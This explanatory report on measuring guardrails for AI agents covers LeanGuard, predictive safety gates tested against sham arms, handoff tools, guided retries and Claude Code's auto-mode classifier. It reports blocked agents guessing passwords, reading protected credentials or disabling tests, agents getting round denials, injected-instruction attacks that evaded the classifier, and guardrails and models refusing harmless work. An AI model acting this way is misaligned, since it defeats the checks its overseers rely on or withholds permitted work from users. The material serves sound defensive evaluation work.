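| A tool that belongs to the agent | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different argument values | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
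| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

In most of the 534 cases, a telecom agent tried to use tools on the customer's phone. A clearer description of who controls each tool might prevent many of these attempts, so the guardrail would not have to deny them.

For the 252 calls with the wrong argument values, LeanGuard can search for a nearby call and prove that the policy permits it. The search found such a call for 88 of them, in a median of two milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method (64) or paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate (18). A permitted correction isn't necessarily the right one, because the customer might object to the change.

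The search ran after the runs had ended, so no agent received a correction. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the corrected call on its own, and 16 of those 22 runs succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests that corrections could help, but an agent that finds the correction itself is probably also handling the rest of the task better. Measuring the benefit would require another experimental arm in which the denial includes the correction. Even if every correction worked, corrections would cover only about 5% of the denials.

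On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents in areas such as travel, medicine and finance, LeanGuard's read-only policy cut success on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. The session had permission to read the customer's own records and public data, but not to write anything. The table shows what LeanGuard did first in the 1,918 harmless cases that the agent solved without it but failed with it.

| First intervention | Cases |
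|---|---|
| Denied the registration of a patient | 992 |
| Denied a write that nobody had authorised | 810 |
| Denied a call it could not fully check | 103 |
| None, so the runs differ by chance | 13 |

The medical tasks began with registering the patient, so denying that step left the agent with no patient to work on. In telecom, by contrast, harmless tasks rarely need a write. Their success rate stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

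Feedback was on in all the guarded DTap runs, but it could not prevent the loss because the agent had no way to obtain the missing permission. The missing permission also makes the security results look better than they should. No direct attack succeeded in travel, finance or legal tasks, but the guarded agents also completed none of the harmless tasks in those areas. A test arm that grants the write permissions each task needs would show how much protection remains when the agent is able to complete its tasks.

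### Advisory and enforced predictions

Some guardrails use a second model to predict what an action will lead to, which adds a lot of computation. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents in three arms. In the first, the agent had no predictions. In the advisory arm, it could ask for a prediction and could ignore it. In the enforced arm, a gate checked each proposed action, blocked those with a high predicted risk and returned the prediction so that the agent could revise its plan.

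The table shows results on digital workflows, such as filing reports and making reservations. The safety score starts at 100 and loses points when the agent violates limits on tools, resources or information.

| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: advisory | Safety: enforced | Completion: none | Completion: advisory | Completion: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
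| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The enforced gate raised the safety score for all four agents, but advisory predictions lowered it for two of them, so safety did not rise steadily as the predictions gained more control. Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen without a guardrail three times, once for each prediction model they paired with it, and it scored 76.8, 78.8 and 77.4. Differences of about two points are therefore probably noise. Advisory predictions lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 to 5.9 points across the three comparisons, which is more than that variation.

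One possible reason, based on the logs, is that the agent treated a prediction of zero risk as confirmation of an action it had already prepared. The researchers describe three runs in which this happened, and the evaluator recorded a violation in two of them.

On simulated household tasks, enforcement raised the rate of confirmed safe success only for Gemini, from 20.4% to 33.0%. It lowered GLM's rate from 28.3% to 21.2%, and the other two agents' rates changed little. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the advisory predictions on these tasks, yet its safe success rate was 5.5 points lower in the advisory arm than without predictions. Either the description of an unused tool changed its behaviour or 5.5 points is within ordinary variation, so smaller changes in the household results deserve little weight.

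The enforced gate raised token use per task to 6.3 times the unguarded level on digital workflows and 3.2 times on household tasks. Some of the extra tokens came from the agent thinking again after a block, which might improve its decisions even if the prediction were worthless. Zhao and colleagues did not test an unguarded agent with the same extra computation, but they did test worthless predictions.

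### Sham arms

In a sham-controlled medical trial, patients in the control group go through everything except the element under test. *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) describes the design as taking the treatment apart, identifying its critical elements and removing the chosen ones. In a sham procedure for an irregular heartbeat, for instance, doctors can sedate the patient and go in through a vein but leave out the puncture inside the heart. Similarly, a sham guardrail still interrupts the agent and returns text, but the researcher has made one part of it meaningless.

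Zhao and colleagues built several shams from the enforced gate. These are results for Qwen3.5-27B on the digital workflows.

| What the agent read | What the gate used | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| The real prediction | The predicted risk | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text | The predicted risk | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| The prediction reversed | The opposite of the predicted risk | 90.1 | 13.7 |
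| The result of trying the action in a sandbox | The risk found in the sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Some of the safety gain survived false or meaningless predictions, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents don't faithfully use the content of the predictions. The sham predictions support a narrower conclusion, because the gate's original risk verdict could have produced all the safety gain that survived. When the researchers replaced the explanation with unrelated text, the gate kept that verdict and could still use it to block risky actions. The gate also kept the verdict when they left the explanation empty, damaged its key words or filled it with padding.

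The unrelated-text arm isolates the effect of the guidance the agent receives. Real guidance gave Qwen a completion score 10.5 points higher and a safety score 3.5 points lower than unrelated text did. For this agent, the protection seems to come from the verdict, while the guidance helps it finish the task. GLM showed the same pattern. For Gemini, real guidance improved both scores, so a team can't assume that its own agent will behave like Qwen.

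The safety score was highest when the predictions were reversed, so that the gate allowed actions classified as risky and blocked those classified as safe. Most actions are safe, so the agent could do little. With Gemini, the reversed gate scored a perfect 100 on safety and 4.7 on completion. If a safety score improves when the guardrail is wrong, it is mostly rewarding inactivity, and the team should judge the guardrail by safe success instead.

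Zhao and colleagues did not run another useful sham, which would block as many calls as the real gate but choose them at random. If this reduced harm just as much, the real gate's way of choosing which calls to block would be adding no protection.

A sham change can also be very small. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) tests guard models on recorded steps and includes a placebo edit that changes only the white space around the data. If that edit changes a guard's verdict, the guard is unstable, and its measured reactions to more meaningful edits need to be corrected for that instability.

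### A way to say "I am blocked"

An agent that can't finish its task may keep trying because nothing in its tools or instructions suggests an acceptable way to stop. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Stop* on 102 software repair tasks. They introduced faults such as a read-only source folder, a missing package or a tool that fails twice and then recovers. Eight models attempted the tasks with and without a tool for handing the problem to a person. Calling this handoff tool ended the run and filed a ticket describing the fault, the evidence and the help needed.

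Six of the faults were lasting barriers that only outside help could remove. For each, the researchers defined what counted as evidence that the barrier was lasting, such as a denied edit followed by a refused attempt to change the file's permissions. Agents nearly always found this evidence, on average by step 8 of 80. The table shows what happened afterwards.

| | Without the handoff tool | With it |
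|---|---|---|
| Average further tool calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that hit the step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests included guessing passwords, reading protected credentials and disabling tests. In runs with a lasting barrier, every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. More than half of the overall reduction in unsafe requests came from one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which made them in 18.0% of its runs without the tool. With the tool, 29 runs still included unsafe requests, and 24 of those were Gemini 3.5 Flash runs.

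Agents could already end a run honestly without the new tool, by submitting their work and marking it as unverified, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of having an honest way to stop. It also can't separate the effect of the tool from that of its instructions to hand off lasting problems, because Chen and colleagues added both together. The permission in those instructions might have produced much of the change by itself. Chandradevan and colleagues saw a similar effect when a search tool's message told Claude Haiku 4.5 that "unknown" was an acceptable answer. An arm with the instructions but no new tool would show how much of the change came from the instructions alone.

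The handoff tool did some harm when the fault was temporary. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed off the task without doing any work, although the sandbox would have recovered after two failed calls. Terra's repair rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. These faults came from the environment rather than a guardrail, but a read-only folder looks the same to an agent either way. On Boundary-Bench, where most restricted tasks still had a permitted solution, a handoff tool might well cause more of these early handoffs.

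Some models ignore the handoff tool. Qwen3-Coder-30B filed a ticket in only 19.7% of runs with a lasting barrier. Chen and colleagues therefore added a monitor that watches for the pattern of evidence, then reminds the agent to review what it can still do and gives it a partly completed ticket. On 102 new tasks, with the handoff tool available in both arms, the monitor raised handoffs from 16.3% to 42.5%. When a script then removed the fault and let the agent continue, final success rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. On tasks without a fault, success barely changed (50.3% and 49.0%). A real person would answer more slowly than the script, and some tickets would need clarification first, since about a third of those in the main experiment didn't fully describe the agent's progress.

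### Letting the agent try again

A guardrail can also return a correction and let the agent revise its tool call. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) built one that looks for mistakes in tool use, such as a missing argument, a skipped step or a pointless call. It allows the call, blocks it or returns a correction. After two failed retries, it blocks the call for good and alerts a person. On 580 scenarios, it raised the scores of six models by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Every model scored higher with this guardrail than with safety instructions in the prompt, which changed scores by −0.3 to +5.5 points.

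Naik and colleagues also compared Claude Opus 4.5's results with and without the guardrail, scenario by scenario. The guardrail turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and 2 of 429 successes into failures. Some of the 30 could be luck, because they report no second unguarded run to show how much results vary by chance. But luck alone would produce about as many new failures as new successes, and there were only 2 new failures, which suggests that most of the 30 improvements are real.

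A more serious concern is that the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the scenarios, ran the guardrail's checks and judged the results, so its feedback may have steered agents towards answers it would later mark as correct. The study also didn't test a guardrail that blocks without giving feedback, so the gain could come from the corrections, the extra attempts or a second model's judgement.

Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) separated some of these parts in *Environment Steering*. Their guardrail uses data-flow control, which tracks where each value in a tool call came from. In a shopping task, for example, a rule can require that the product the agent buys comes from the user's order history rather than from an advertisement in an email. They tested the same rules on AgentDyn with three different responses to a violation, using Qwen3 235B as the agent. Attack success was close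 to zero with all three.

| Response to a violation | Change in task success (points) |
|---|---|
| End the run | −36.2 |
| Generic retry: say that the call violated a security policy | −10.5 |
| Guided retry: return the failed rule, the relevant records and the permitted sources | +6.5 |

Letting the agent continue added 25.7 points, and the guidance added another 17.0. Both gains are far larger than the two points that feedback added in LeanGuard. A message can help only in runs where the guardrail denies an action, and the share of such runs differed greatly. In LeanGuard's repeat with Qwen3.5-4B, 65 of 400 runs included a denial. On AgentDyn, where every run contained a planted attack, ending the run at the first violation removed well over half of the successes.

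Besides changing the wording, the guided retry made the agent write the new call as a database query that draws its values from named sources, which may prevent mistakes by itself. A model also wrote the rules separately for each task, so the guidance could include an instruction like "buy the shirt from the order history", which restates what the user wanted. That reminder might help the agent even if nothing had been blocked. Researchers could test this with a sham arm that gives the reminder at the same point without enforcing the rule.

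Guidance also can't make up for a bad rule. On another benchmark, Kimi K2.5 completed nearly all tasks without the guardrail and fewer with it, because some generated rules forbade safe actions.

### The order in which to change and retest

These results suggest first making the changes that determine whether the agent has any permitted way to reach its goal, and only then improving how it finds one.

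1. Correct the permissions and the policy. Replay known solutions under the new settings, then rerun both harmless tasks and attacks, since each added permission may also help an attacker.

2. Correct the verdicts. Narrow the rules that cause mistaken blocks, and replay recorded calls through the old and new versions. The replay shows which harmless calls now pass and which harmful ones do too. Run the agent again only when those changes look right.

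3. Decide what happens to the run after a block. If the guardrail ends the run, try allowing a limited number of further attempts. Keep the hard stop for cases where another attempt is dangerous in itself, such as an effort to break out of a sandbox.

4. Rewrite the message. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) treats a permission denial as something the agent can't fix, so that it should stop and tell the user. That is right for an outright ban but wrong for a call that only lacks a confirmation, and the message should make clear which it is. It should also name the permitted next step. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) reports that agents recovered from a missing permission in 53% of trials when the message named the login tool, compared with 28% when it only asked them to re-authorise. Advice meant for broken tools should not appear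 in a denial. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, found that it can mislead agents into getting round the denial, and that removing it from denials alone left recovery from real faults almost unchanged. To retest the wording cheaply, fork runs at the block and return the old message in one branch and the new one in the other.

5. Add a way out. Tell the agent when to use it, and include tasks with temporary faults or permitted alternatives in the test, because those are where it will give up too early.

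6. Add predictions or other expensive checks last, and test each against a sham. If the sham does as well on both safety and completion, leave the check out.

After each step, the team should compare the guardrail with the previous version on both harm and task success. In LeanGuard, the judge model flagged 5.6% of runs with bare denials and 6.5% of runs with feedback. That difference could easily be chance, but a team that measured only success would have missed it. Repeated adjustment also fits a guardrail to the tasks used for testing, so the team should set some tasks aside at the start. Chen and colleagues, for example, fixed their monitor's rules before running it on new tasks. For the final test, the team should compare the complete guardrail with no guardrail on the tasks it set aside, because parts that helped separately may not help together.

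## Measuring a guardrail already in use

A team's test tasks never quite match what people ask an agent to do after release, so the team also has to measure the guardrail in live use. This is harder than running an experiment because users choose their own settings and nobody labels real actions as harmful or harmless. One example is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic has published figures for it from real traffic, a controlled study and production sessions, and independent researchers have also tested it.

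### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, the classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and most other actions. It does not review file reads, file searches or edits inside the project folder. The user can inspect those edits through version control.

The classifier has two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to err towards blocking. Actions it allows run at once. When it flags an action, a slower second stage reads the same material, reasons about it and makes the final decision.

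Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool results because attackers can plant instructions in them. As a result, the classifier sometimes can't check where a value came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

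When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without trying to get around the block. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the reason in most sessions is now just the name of the rule the action matched, such as "Data Exfiltration". After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary permission prompts again.

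There is nobody to prompt during an unattended run. In March, Anthropic ended such runs when they reached either limit. Now the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. The agent can therefore finish any safe work that remains, but neither limit stops it from looping.

### The March figures

Anthropic measured mistaken blocks on real tool calls by its employees, and missed harms on two sets of dangerous actions.

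| Test set | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed harms, 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed harms, 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage can only overturn the filter's blocks, so the rate of mistaken blocks was bound to fall and the rate of missed harms could only rise. It removed about 810 mistaken blocks on the 10,000 real calls and let through another five or six dangerous actions on the 52 real cases.

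The 17% corresponds to nine cases out of 52. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ cases, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\qquad\text{with } z=1.96$$

With $\hat p=9/52$, the interval for the classifier's miss rate on such actions runs from about 9% to 30%. The increase caused by the slower stage is just as uncertain, at roughly 4 to 23 points. Anthropic would need about 600 cases to know the miss rate to within three points. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%, so Anthropic may have averaged several passes.

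The interval also does not account for two likely biases. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. Its engineers used these cases to tune the fast filter and to choose what the classifier reads, so the classifier probably performs better on them than it would on new ones.

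In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite shared history.

### People compared with the classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study of 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Testers stopped it in 143 sessions (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

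Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 commands and the testers alone stopped six. The rest of the paired table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier's lead is 75.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2.7 points either way if the pairs are independent. They may not be, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it planted. If testers saw the same few repeatedly, the classifier's 89% depends on those few. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain why the classifier alone stopped 800 commands and the testers alone stopped six. Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than using just the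 classifier.

Every command in this table was dangerous, so the table doesn't measure mistaken blocks. A classifier that blocked everything would score 1,053 out of 1,053, and so would a tester who rejected every prompt. Anthropic could provide some of the missing information by reporting how often the testers and the classifier rejected the ordinary prompts in the same sessions.

The testers may also have been less careful than real users, because they weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. But their attention clearly faded, since they stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

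Anthropic's tests with attackers have similar gaps. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic strengthened it, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't report whether the stronger version also blocks more harmless actions.

In another test, by Trajectory Labs, no planted instruction succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded even with the permission checks bypassed, or about two in 2,160 if each model faced all 720 attempts. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to prevent in that test, because the models themselves provided nearly all the protection.

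*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures both the harm a guardrail fails to prevent and the safe commands it blocks. In each of its 102 tasks, a harmless-looking command runs a program that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless program, so blocking the command in a twin is a mistake. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A guardrail that first ran each command in a disposable copy and looked at its effects lowered mistaken blocks to 2.0% and harm to 6.9%.

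The researchers ran auto mode with another company's model as its classifier, so their results describe auto mode's design more than the version people use. Anthropic could still show some testers in its own study a harmless command that closely resembles a dangerous one.

### An independent stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found much higher error rates than Anthropic did. They gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting unused branches. Most of the requests were vague, and the permitted targets had close neighbours that the agent was not supposed to touch. They then judged each of the 253 actions that would change something.

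| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

These rates don't contradict the 17% and 0.4% from March, because the two tests differ in several ways.

- Ji and colleagues deliberately chose cases on the boundary of what the user had authorised. Anthropic's 52 cases are accidents from ordinary work, and its 10,000 calls are mostly routine.
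- The total of 253 includes 93 file edits that auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited those lists instead, and all 51 unauthorised edits went through.
- When auto mode blocked a service restart, the agent often tried again, and each blocked retry counted as another mistaken block.
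- The scoring sometimes used a rule that the request didn't contain. Some requests asked the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" without the word "my", but only the user's own jobs counted as authorised.

Later work suggests that the missing rules explain much of the classifier's error. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code and two competing products on the same 128 tasks. Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 unauthorised actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%), a difference that could easily be chance. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool output.

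Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its mistaken blocks fell from 42% to 2%. The added rules came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which a real user's instructions won't be.

They also ran the whole tasks again with the rules in the request, which helped far more on these tasks than any guardrail had. The agent proposed no unauthorised action, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

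Their results also show that a single test run can be misleading. The classifier judged the same 24 unauthorised actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. In another test, they replaced the classifier's model with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, which refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the slower stage. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block, so misses fell from 10 of 24 to one. Mistaken blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134, so a team that tracked only missed harms would have mistaken a broken classifier for a great improvement.

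Ji and colleagues also compared auto mode with running the agent without permission checks, using the same model and tasks. The agent safely finished 38 of the 128 tasks without checks and 42 in auto mode. In auto mode, it finished five more service restarts and one fewer clean-up task. Each task ran only once in each setting, and the interval around the four-task gain runs from a loss of about ten tasks to a gain of about 18, so auto mode could have helped, hurt or made no difference overall on these tasks.

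### Claims from production

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

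Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions. The evidence is weak, partly because the comparison covers only flagged sessions. In an invented example, each mode has 100,000 sessions, and 63 sessions in each contain serious unrequested harm. The safety systems flag all 63, along with some harmless sessions. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because those run longer and contain more actions, the share is 2.4%. That would produce the published gap even though the two modes were equally dangerous. If the systems flagged fewer auto-mode sessions than manual ones, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than the published one.

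To compare the modes, one needs the harm rate over all sessions:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{flagged})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{flagged})+P(\text{not flagged})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{not flagged})$$

Anthropic published only $P(\text{harm}\mid\text{flagged})$. It could estimate the rest by reporting the number of flagged sessions in each mode and grading a random sample of the unflagged ones.

Users also chose their mode, and some leave auto mode for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto who checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. Manual sessions may therefore offer more chances to damage a production system, however good the review is. This probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because it also appeared at lower severity levels, where production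 work should matter less.

The productivity claim has the same weakness. Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. But people who already give agents a lot of work have the most to gain from fewer prompts, so they may be the most likely to adopt auto mode. A count of pull requests also doesn't show how many were good enough to merge.

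Vorwerck adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This is convenient, but it follows almost directly from removing the prompts. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions contained a denial. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but a classifier that blocked actions at random could produce the same 10%.

### What people do without auto mode

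Much of the case for auto mode depends on what its users would do without it. Experiments usually compare a guardrail with no guardrail or with careful human review, but few users consistently work in either of these ways.

Most people approve nearly every prompt. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March and 97% in August, and the tester study suggests that this is partly because people stop reading the prompts. This decline in attention, called approval fatigue, affects careful developers too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The sample wasn't representative, and people may underreport careless habits.

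Unclear approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but didn't make its effects clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. We can't tell from that count how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions ran with it on and had no problems.

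Other users write rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python to run anything, which is nearly the same. It is unclear whether those are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that such rules reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent can do unchecked. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules while it is on, so it can restore checks that these users had removed.

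Finally, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Suppose people in the other three-quarters stopped dangerous commands as often as the paid testers did. Over all sessions, people would then stop

$$0.25\times 0+0.75\times 13.6\%=10.2\%$$

of them. Auto mode has to beat that figure to improve safety for the average session, which is much easier than beating a careful reviewer. For someone who really does read every prompt, Anthropic itself called auto mode "arguably a regression" in March.

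The drawbacks also differ between these users. People who had bypassed all checks gain some protection but now have some actions blocked by mistake, while those who had approved each action by hand no longer see most of the prompts but may lose some protection. Averaging the two groups would hide both changes, so a team should report results separately by the mode people used before.

### Shadow mode

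A team can run a guardrail on live work in shadow mode, without enforcing its verdicts. Reviewers can then check the calls it would have blocked and a random sample of those it would have allowed. This gives the rate of mistaken blocks on real work, which the tester study couldn't measure. The sample should also include actions that normally skip the guardrail, such as the file edits in Ji and colleagues' test.

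Measuring missed harms this way takes much more reviewing, because harmful calls are rare among the allowed ones. If reviewers find no harmful calls in a random sample of $n$, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$. A clean sample of 3,000 calls is therefore consistent with a rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 harmful calls per million. Sampling deletions and uploads more heavily helps, as long as the team corrects for this when it calculates the overall rate.

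The reviewers shouldn't treat a user's approval as proof that an action was harmless. OpenAI compared the decisions of Auto-review, its counterpart to auto mode, with requests that its own staff had approved, and reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the actions that needed permission to leave the sandbox. If staff approved some of those requests out of habit, Auto-review may have been right to block some of the remaining 0.9% and wrong to allow some of the 99.1%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep working rather than trust.

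A guardrail in shadow mode blocks nothing, so shadow mode is safe only while other protection stays in place. A team can run a new classifier in shadow mode behind the existing prompts and sandbox, but it should keep enforcing guardrails that people already rely on and absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on sending credentials outside the company. Like a replay, shadow mode can't show what the agent would have done after a block.

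### Random assignment

If the team assigns auto mode at random, heavy users and risky work will be spread about evenly across the two groups. The team should randomize the default setting, let people change it, and compare everyone by the default they received. Comparing people by the mode they ended up using would bring self-selection back.

Suppose 80% of the sessions in the group with auto mode as the default use it, compared with 20% in the other group. There are 2.0 harmful sessions per thousand in the first group and 2.6 in the other. The new default therefore prevents 0.6 harmful sessions per thousand. To estimate the effect on sessions whose mode the default changed, the team divides by the difference in use:

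$$\frac{2.0-2.6}{0.80-0.20}=-1.0\text{ per thousand}$$

This second estimate assumes that the default affects harm only through the mode people use, and that nobody chooses auto mode just because it wasn't the default. People on one team often share code and settings, so assigning whole teams is better than assigning individuals.

Random assignment is safe if the organisation would accept either setting anyway. The team should keep the absolute prohibitions in both groups, exclude work where a single mistake would be disastrous, and set a rule in advance for stopping early if either group does badly. Nobody should lose checks they want to create an unguarded group.

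Anthropic could safely study users who already bypass the checks. Claude Code sometimes asks users whose default is another mode whether they want to switch to auto mode. Anthropic could ask a random half of the bypass users now and the rest a month later. Nobody would lose any protection, and comparing the two halves during that month would show the effect of the offer.

Serious harm is rare, so these experiments need to be very large. If serious harm occurs in one session in 10,000, a team needs about 470,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that auto mode halves the rate. The team needs even more if sessions by the same user resemble one another. A company as large as Anthropic can run such an experiment, but most of its customers can't. Those customers can instead measure abandoned tasks, mistaken blocks and cost, and combine these with estimates of harm from isolated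 tests.

### Staged release

A staged release gives a guardrail to a few users first and to more later, so a serious fault reaches fewer people. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a staged release of auto mode, starting with a research preview for Team customers, with Enterprise and API customers to follow within days. In August auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

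Releasing a guardrail in stages by customer plan limits the damage but makes the effect hard to measure. Customers on different plans do different work, and Anthropic changed the classifier and released new models between the stages. A simple comparison of the months before and after release would mix the effects of all these differences.

A team can avoid this by randomizing the order in which groups of users receive the guardrail. In any given week, the team can compare groups that have the guardrail with groups still waiting for it, all using the same model version. This design suits a guardrail that the team has already decided to adopt, because every group eventually receives it.

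Staged release is safe if the team can quickly restore the old setting and the first groups do work whose mistakes are easy to undo. Each stage also has to last long enough for the team to notice any harm. If a stage covers 30,000 sessions without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000. A week without complaints from 500 sessions is therefore not a good reason to move on to production systems.

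### Random review of blocks

Once the guardrail is blocking calls, a team can send a random sample of the blocks to a reviewer. Claude Code lists recent denials and has a hook that passes the exact input of each denied call to the team's own software, which could pick one in ten for review. Relying on user complaints would give a biased picture, because users won't complain about a mistaken block if the agent works around it without their noticing.

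Reviewing a random sample of 200 blocks gives the share of blocks that were mistaken, accurate to within about seven percentage points. Because dangerous calls are rare, that share will be much higher than the 0.4% of harmless calls that Anthropic's classifier blocked. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, the March error rates imply about 40 mistaken blocks and eight correct ones in 10,000 calls, so 83% of the blocks would be mistaken.

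Reviewing blocked calls is safe because the calls stay blocked, though the team has to protect any private data in the records. This review can't reveal harmful calls that the guardrail missed, so the team should also review a random sample of the calls it allowed.

A team can also run a randomized test to measure how blocks affect task success. The scaffold returns the usual denial for a random half of the blocked actions and asks the user whether to allow the other half. If more tasks succeed when the user decides, the denials are probably keeping the agent from finishing some tasks. This test is safer than randomly lifting blocks because a person must approve a blocked action before it runs.

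Asking people for approval works only if the prompts are rare and clear enough for people to read them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which simulates approval fatigue, finds that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the important ones, though its results depend on assumptions about how quickly people tire. The paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, so a team should exclude from these prompts any block where one careless click could do lasting damage.

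## Weighing safety gains against the failures caused

By this stage, a team may know how many harms its guardrail prevents, how many tasks it causes to fail, how much it delays the agent and what it costs to run. These figures are in different units, so the team still has to decide whether the gains are worth the losses.

### The net-effect formula

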